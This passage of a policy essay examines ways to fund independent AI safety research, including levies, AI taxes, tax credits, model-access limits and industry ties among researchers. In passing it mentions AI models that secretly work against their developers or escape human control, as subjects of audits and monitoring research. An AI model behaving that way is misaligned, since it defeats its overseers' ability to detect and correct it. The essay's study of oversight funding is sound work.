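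The other main model for a levy is the fee that American drug companies have paid since 1992 to fund drug reviews by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Critics object that user fees can make a regulator depend on the companies it regulates. The fees now pay for well over half of the FDA's work on human drugs. Congress has to renew them every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates with the industry over the fees and review deadlines. A company can't withhold its fee if the FDA rejects its drug, but the industry as a whole can bargain for faster decisions. If Congress let the fees lapse, the agency would lose many of its reviewers.

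The fees also let the FDA hire more staff and shorten the wait for new drugs, which patients wanted too. The accounting board's fee is still a better model for AI, because it doesn't expire and the commission that approves it isn't funded by it. But thousands of listed companies share the accounting fee, while a handful of developers would provide most of the money for an AI fund. If one of them refused to pay and went to court, the fund would need a large reserve to keep operating until the case ended.

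Brundage and colleagues thought that even a small levy could greatly expand AI auditing, though they recommended none of the alternatives to payment by the assessed company. They were most interested in payment by insurers or regulators, who have more reason than developers to want an accurate estimate of the risks. Waiting for better evidence is reasonable, but companies will keep choosing their own assessors in the meantime. According to Kalkar and colleagues, leading developers and the Trump administration have already endorsed a voluntary accord that leaves this choice with the companies.

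### AI taxes that pay for other things

Most proposals to tax AI have little to do with safety research. In *34 Ways to Tax AI*, Ramzanali (2026) lists taxes on data centres, chips, data, AI companies' revenue and employers who replace workers, among others. He argues that, besides raising money, taxes could make companies bear the costs they impose on communities, discourage layoffs and limit concentrations of power.

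Senator Mark Kelly's bill, introduced in September 2026, would tax digital advertising, AI use and AI companies' "excess profits". According to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026), the money would go to job programmes, small businesses and higher unemployment benefits. One of the fund's aims is "mitigating harms associated with increased adoption of artificial intelligence", which might cover some safety research, though that research would have to compete with support for people who had lost their jobs. The fund would start with $30 billion from the Treasury, to be repaid over time. One percent of that is $300 million, more than three times the annual budget of the UK AI Security Institute.

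A House bill would tax tokens, the short pieces of text that AI models process and produce, and spend the revenue on housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*).

Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time tax that AI companies would pay in shares, giving the government a 50 percent stake. The returns would fund dividends for taxpayers and services such as education and health care. This could give the government the same conflict of interest as an institute endowed with a developer's shares. Half of Anthropic would be worth $750 billion at its listing price, so a safety finding that cut the share price by 10 percent would cost the public $75 billion. Neither Sanders's bill nor Kelly's had any co-sponsors by late September.

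The tax scholar Reuven Avi-Yonah would use a tax mainly to change how AI systems behave. In an interview with Michigan Law, he suggests treating an AI agent as a legal person with its own bank account, instructing it to maximise the balance, and taxing it more if it does harm. He would prefer an outside agency, rather than the tax authority, to measure the harm. His plan would therefore create a need for independent research, but he does not propose using the tax to pay for it.

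### A tax credit for companies' own research

*AI Security Tax Incentive*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a 25 percent tax credit for AI developers' own safety research. The credit would expire after ten years. To qualify, a company would have to spend more on such research than in the previous year, publish its findings (with redactions for security) and maintain a public plan for managing risks. The eight eligible subjects range from preventing attacks on AI systems to studying how people work with AI.

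In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, Haykel gives the example of a company with $1 billion in pre-tax income and $40 million in eligible research. A 25 percent credit on that research would be $10 million. He describes the $10 million as income on which the company would pay no tax, but at the federal rate of 21 percent, that would save it only $2.1 million. A true credit would cut its tax bill by the full $10 million.

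The example also doesn't separate new research from old. If the credit applied to all $40 million, a company that had spent $39 million the year before could receive $10 million for adding $1 million of research. Applying it only to the increase would cost the government $250,000.

This money might produce valuable research, since developers have the best access to their own models, but the research would not be independent. Although the company would have to publish the research, it would still choose the questions, employ the researchers and decide whether to keep paying them. Congress could instead offer developers the credit for paying into an independent fund. Either way, an ordinary credit has no immediate value to a company that owes no tax, so Haykel suggests that loss-making developers could receive the credit as cash or sell it.

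### What to charge

The amount a levy raises can depend heavily on whether it is charged on revenue or operating profit. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, as Fortune reported in November. A levy of 0.1 percent of revenue would have raised $17 million for the quarter, while a levy on operating profit would have raised nothing.

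That $17 million is nearly twice what the AI Safety Fund awarded in its first two rounds, and it would have increased Anthropic's operating loss by about 3 percent. Four such quarters would raise $68 million. At 1.1 percent, the rate that online gambling companies pay in Britain on their gross gambling yield, the levy would have raised $187 million in the same quarter.

Income from a profit levy would also be erratic. Anthropic had made an operating profit in the previous quarter, so researchers would have received money for one quarter and none for the next. AI developers can reduce their profits by buying more computing power, so a profit levy might raise least when they are competing hardest to build new models.

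Revenue is harder to define for companies with other businesses. A levy on all of Google's revenue would mostly be a charge on advertising, but a levy only on AI sales would miss the AI that Google builds into its search engine. A levy on AI development spending avoids this problem. The FRONTIER Act defines such spending broadly enough to include rented computing power, which the voluntary assessment fund's charge on capital spending could miss. But the definition also includes security and evaluation, so a levy based on it would charge companies more for doing safety work. Lawmakers could exempt that work, though companies would then have a reason to label ordinary development as safety work.

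A levy based on training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, would cover even models that a company never releases. Both the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. At a rate of $1 million per 10²⁶ operations, a company that used five times that amount would pay $5 million. If it then trained an equally capable model with half the compute, it would pay $2.5 million, although the new model might be just as dangerous.

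Brundage and colleagues point out that developers can now improve a model's answers by using more computing power each time it runs. A levy on training would not cover that computing power. Regulators would also need access to confidential records to check what each company owed.

A fee for each release would match the cost of testing new models, but companies could avoid it by releasing fewer models or calling a new one an update. At $5 million a release, a company that combined four releases into two would save $10 million. The fee could also discourage a company from releasing a safer version, and it would not apply to powerful models used only internally.

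Revenue is probably the best main base for the levy, because auditors already check it and companies can't easily reduce it without losing sales. A minimum charge on development spending could cover companies that have few sales or don't sell AI separately. If each developer owed 0.1 percent of its AI revenue or its AI development spending, whichever was greater, one that spent $2 billion before selling anything would pay $2 million.

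### Objections

Developers may pass the cost of the levy on to users. If Anthropic passed on the full 0.1 percent, a $20 monthly subscription would cost 2 cents more. The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood argue in Brookings' *The future of tax policy* that taxes on AI should exempt sales between businesses, because otherwise each company in a supply chain may pay tax on the taxes already included in its suppliers' prices. A levy on frontier AI developers alone would not build up this way, though their business customers might pay slightly more.

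Small companies could find even a low levy burdensome if it required much paperwork. New York's $500 million revenue threshold would exempt them, but a company that crossed it could suddenly owe 0.1 percent of its entire revenue, or $501,000 on revenue of $501 million. Charging only the revenue above the threshold would cut that bill to $1,000, while reducing Anthropic's by only $500,000 a year.

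Critics of token taxes argue that American customers would switch to foreign providers. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter that summarises their arguments, adds that token prices have fallen roughly 200-fold a year for two years. A fixed tax of 1 cent per million tokens would be 0.1 percent of a $10 price, but 20 percent once the price had fallen to 5 cents, which could well drive customers abroad. A levy set at 0.1 percent of revenue would stay at that rate as prices fell, too little to be worth changing providers for. It could also apply to all sales in the country, wherever the developer was based, so a developer could not avoid it by moving its headquarters. Collecting from a foreign company with no local office would still be difficult.

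A levy is harder to apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developer may earn little from them, while other companies make money by running them for customers. A minimum charge on development spending would reach a large domestic developer that gives its models away, but a foreign one with no local sales would pay nothing. Its competitors could fairly complain that they were paying for research on its models. That research would still be worth funding, and it would be easier than most because researchers can study an open-weight model without its developer's permission.

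A treasury may divert levy money to other purposes, as California did with its tobacco tax. The bills before Congress propose many other uses for AI companies' money. One way to reduce this risk is to approve the research budget first and then set the levy rate to match it. If the budget were $100 million and the developers' combined revenue were $200 billion, each would owe 0.05 percent of its revenue. There would be no growing surplus for the treasury to claim, but whoever approved the budget could cut it after an unwelcome finding. Approving the budget for five years at a time would make that harder.

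Developers might also stop giving voluntarily, as gambling companies did when the British levy replaced donations. They may ask to deduct their grants from what they owe, but this would let them choose which researchers to fund again. The lost grants would be small compared with the levy. OpenAI's $2 million for research on children, for example, is less than an eighth of what Anthropic would have paid for one quarter at 0.1 percent. Developers could do more damage by withdrawing free computing credits or early access to their models. Researchers could use levy money to buy computing power elsewhere, but only the developer can let them study a model before its release.

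## Dependence that remains when the money is separated

A levy could take every decision about research money away from AI developers, but researchers would still need the developers' models. Many would also have friends, former colleagues or possible employers at the companies. These ties are a good reason to doubt the assumption behind the case for arm's-length funding, that closing the five points of control removes a funder's influence.

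### Access to models

Taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute's testing, so no developer can cut its budget, but developers can still withhold their models. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that the two companies would not let the institute test their new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. The institute could not overrule the companies. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) had already pointed out that such institutes have no regulatory powers.

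The earlier formula for renewal pressure also applies to model access. Suppose a group takes no money from a developer, but 80 percent of its research uses that developer's unreleased models. If publishing a critical report raises the chance of losing access by 30 percentage points, the expected loss from publishing it is 24 percent of the group's research (0.80 × 0.30).

A company can also weaken a test without refusing it. Testers who have to hurry, or who cannot look inside a model, are more likely to miss a dangerous ability. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, testers can only question the model and read its answers. Grey-box access also shows them some of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible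 next word. White-box access lets them inspect the whole model and retrain it. Most outside testers get only black-box access, little technical information and a few days. Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Companies have legitimate reasons to limit access. Testers who can retrain a model may learn how to get round its safeguards, and outsiders can sometimes work out a model's size and design from its word probabilities. Supervising testers also takes employees' time. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts and on-site reading rooms. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for companies to give outside testers "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term, which leaves companies a lot of discretion.

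OpenAI's embedded assessments were supposed to go much further. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quoted Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal messages. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

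Apollo had planned to put six evaluators inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether its models secretly work against their developers. In December its head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had limited the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). Researchers at Nightingale said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion (EconoTimes, 2026, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*). Meinke's public complaint, made while the pilot was under way, suggests that OpenAI had not bought Apollo's silence, but Apollo still can't report on training it never saw.

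Access can also give a company some control over publication. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar promise. But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators publish (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026). The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. This fear is reasonable, but some trade secrets may also be evidence of danger.

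One proposed protection would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would stop secrets from spreading directly, but it would also make evaluators more dependent on a single company.

Evaluators have more bargaining power if they all insist on the same terms, because a company would then find it harder to replace a demanding evaluator with an easier one. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) described a letter, backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, that set conditions for embedding evaluators. A voluntary standard called AEF-1 also lists minimum conditions for outside tests, including enough technical access for testers to assess what they are testing. Neither the letter nor the standard can compel a company to give evaluators access.

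Researchers can study released models without asking permission, but they may be sued or lose their accounts. American copyright law restricts breaking digital locks, with limited exemptions for research, according to *FLARE-AI* (2026). Brundage and colleagues recommend a safe harbour, a legal protection for researchers who test systems in good faith and report flaws responsibly. It would cover account suspensions as well as lawsuits, and researchers would lose it if they misused sensitive information. Developers could promise much of this on their websites now, without waiting for a law. A safe harbour would not help researchers who need access to a model before its release.

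Free computing power creates a similar dependence. In *Signals in the Noise*, a paper on detecting AI systems that escape human control, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) argue that an organisation that relies on a developer's computers is badly placed to judge that developer.

### People who move between companies and watchdogs

Outside organisations often hire from the companies they examine. The UK institute recruited from OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Wallsten, *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, Technology Policy Institute, 2026). METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had worked at OpenAI. People also move the other way. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving, joined Anthropic in 2025.

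Former employees of AI developers know how the companies train their models and where problems are likely to be, so a watchdog that refused to hire them would probably do worse work. But they may still own shares in the company or have close friends there. Researchers who hope for a job at a developer also have a reason not to upset it, even if their grants are secure. A watchdog can require staff to sell their shares and can keep them off assessments of a former employer for a few years, but it has much less control over where they apply next.

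Research on social media shows how common such ties can become. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They looked for authors whom Meta, X, Google or Microsoft had employed or funded, or who had worked with the companies' employees. Under the journals' rules, 49 percent of the papers had a tie recent enough to require disclosure, but only 20 percent mentioned any tie.

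Most of the 1,210 authors had no ties that the researchers could find, and 10 percent of authors accounted for 79 percent of the companies' support. Authors with six or more papers in these journals almost always had ties. Companies may seek out prominent scientists, or working with a company may help scientists become prominent, and the study doesn't show which. Either way, an intermediary that wants experienced reviewers without industry ties may find very few.

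### Questions that nobody funds

Undone science is research that would be useful to the public but nobody does, usually because nobody will pay for it. A company can contribute to these gaps without interfering in any study. *The Science for Profit Model* describes how companies fund research that may be methodologically sound but is bound to produce "safe" results because of its subject. The gaps grow as researchers specialise in funded subjects and train students in them.

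An intermediary's founding documents can lock in this kind of bias. The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's original agreement with Philip Morris International made the foundation's funding conditional on research into less harmful products, rather than tobacco control more broadly. *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World’s scientific outputs* reports that the agreement described the foundation as "free from influence" by the company. In 2020 the wording changed to "free from improper influence".

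Peer review does little to correct the problem because reviewers judge only the papers and proposals that reach them, and can't make up for studies that nobody carried out. Reviewers may also share the authors' ties. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that 34 percent of the academic editors who handled the social media papers had ties to the companies, as did about 30 percent of the reviewers who had agreed to be named. If anonymous reviewers resemble the named ones, about four in five papers had at least one author, editor or reviewer with a tie.

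The subjects of the papers fit this explanation. Papers with industry ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation, which often concerns users' choices. They were rare in research on how platforms themselves affect what happens, where findings are more likely to embarrass a company. There were nearly twice as many papers on misinformation as on platforms' effects, but other scientists cited each of them about half as often. The researchers say they haven't shown that industry money caused this. Companies may simply support people who were already interested in misinformation.

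For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Researchers in every discipline valued studies with human participants more than they conducted them, and named lack of time and money as the biggest obstacles. One researcher had to abandon a study of how people interact with AI, expected to cost $300,000, after losing a major grant. Another estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000.

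The survey doesn't show that AI companies caused this gap. Human studies are slow, some respondents doubted their methods, and technical researchers tended to value them less. Even a fund with no industry money could therefore neglect them if it mainly rewarded quick publication. An intermediary can fill such gaps by choosing research topics itself and reserving money for them, as Italy's medicines agency did for studies that drug companies had little reason to fund.

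### Governments and foundations as funders

An intermediary that chooses the subjects needs to be free of pressure from its own backers. The United States announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models and help set standards. It had about a dozen staff and a budget of $10 million. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the Commerce Secretary described its previous mission as "censorship". The renamed centre has tested models before release, so Wallsten goes too far in writing that the government dismantled the institute, but he is right that a change of government altered its purpose in under two years.

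Britain renamed its own institute in February 2025, replacing "safety" with "security". Wallsten sees this as a similar decline. The British case is weaker evidence, because the institute has since kept a large budget and started the Alignment Project. Both cases show that a government can change a research agenda without consulting the researchers. Cuts at the EPA expose the Health Effects Institute to the same risk.

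Other hosts have different weaknesses. Oxford University closed its Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to humanity's survival, in April 2024, even though the institute had donors. The faculty it belonged to had stopped it from raising money in 2020 and declined to renew staff contracts in 2023. The institute blamed administrative friction, while some accounts point to controversies over its director. The Partnership on AI, which technology companies founded and largely funded, has survived, but Wallsten thinks its need for their goodwill pushes it towards consensus.

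He proposes a new institute of about 14 scholars that would study how companies and governments compete over AI and which rules work. It would not need access to AI companies' models, so the companies could not punish it by refusing access. They would fund it with an endowment of about $250 million but would have no board seats, vetoes or right to take the money back.

The design avoids several of these dangers, though the endowment is a little small. Spending $12 million a year would take 4.8 percent of it, and the safer rate of 4 percent would require $300 million. The bigger limitation is that the institute could not find out whether an unreleased model deceives its developers, only whether companies keep their safety promises in public.

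### The case for refusing industry money

Bollinger and colleagues want an international organisation to watch for AI systems operating outside human control. Its reports could seriously harm developers' interests, so they argue that most of its money should come from philanthropists who are independent of the companies. They don't assume that people at AI companies are dishonest, but they think competition pushes companies to weaken their safety promises whatever anyone intends. They also think that even accurate information from a company needs the scrutiny given to any interested party's account of itself.

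A company could give through a foundation or a donor-advised fund (an account at a charity from which the donor recommends grants). Bollinger and colleagues argue that this recreates the same dependence "at one remove" and deserves as much caution as a direct gift. The organisation receiving the grants still has to worry about where next year's money will come from.

Refusing the money also denies a company the credibility it would gain from funding respected researchers. The alcohol executives wanted a government institute's name on their trial for that credibility. A group that has never taken a developer's money doesn't have to persuade the public that its conflict-of-interest rules worked. It can also choose its subjects without wondering which ones a company would support. If enough researchers refuse, journals and governments will be able to consult experts without industry ties, whom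 social media research largely lacks.

The argument against taking industry money is strongest for voluntary donations to groups that judge particular companies' models, and weaker for a levy, which a company can't withhold. Bollinger and colleagues would themselves accept computing power, access to models and seconded staff from developers under written agreements, which they regard as a practical necessity. Refusing a company's money therefore doesn't make researchers independent of the company.

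### What philanthropy can replace

Philanthropists have influence too, as Bollinger and colleagues largely accept. Foundations don't answer to voters, can change their priorities quickly, and in AI safety are mostly American or British. The field's donors also share assumptions about which AI risks matter and how soon they will arrive, and those assumptions could shape what researchers look for. The paper proposes limiting the share of the budget that may come from any one donor or region. This is sensible, but hard to achieve in a field that depends so heavily on Coefficient. A group that refuses industry money to stay independent would also need a rule for donors who own shares in AI companies, such as Anthropic's co-founders.

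Whether philanthropy is too small depends on what it has to fund. The monitoring organisation would need about $50 million over its first two or three years. That is at most $25 million a year, or 2.5 percent of what Coefficient planned to spend on AI safety in 2026. Regular assessments of every frontier developer would cost much more. At the top of Koivula and Tlaie's range, five developers would contribute $250 million a year, a quarter of Coefficient's planned spending.

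For now, groups that assess particular models have good reason to refuse voluntary company money, because philanthropists can afford to support them. Refusing levy money awarded by an independent body would be harder to justify, especially if the alternative is funding from a single foundation.

### Evidence that could settle it

Research doesn't settle how far industry money changes what universities study. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* notes that some studies find a shift towards companies' needs and others do not. It also criticises the studies' heavy reliance on surveys, interviews and case studies, since researchers may not notice what has influenced them.

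A better test would compare what different funders pay for. Before any grants go out, regulators, outside scientists and people affected by AI could list the most important unanswered questions. Several years later, someone who didn't know the source of each grant could record which of these questions it had been used to study, so that the totals could be compared by type of funding. If levies had funded as many questions with potentially damaging answers for developers as philanthropy had, the case for refusing levy money would be much weaker. If research funded through intermediaries consistently left those questions out, even when companies could not withdraw, Bollinger and colleagues would have been right to be so cautious.

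Such a comparison would need complete funding records. Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked the CVs of journal editors and found that public sources had revealed only 14 percent of the years in which a company had funded the editors. Intermediaries could fix this by requiring applicants to list all their funding, past jobs and shareholdings.

Evaluators could test separately for dependence on access by keeping a shared record of every request to study a model, the company's answer, and what the evaluator had last published about that company. If critics lost access just as often when they took no company money, refusing the money would not have protected them, and a legal right to test the models would help them more than new funding.
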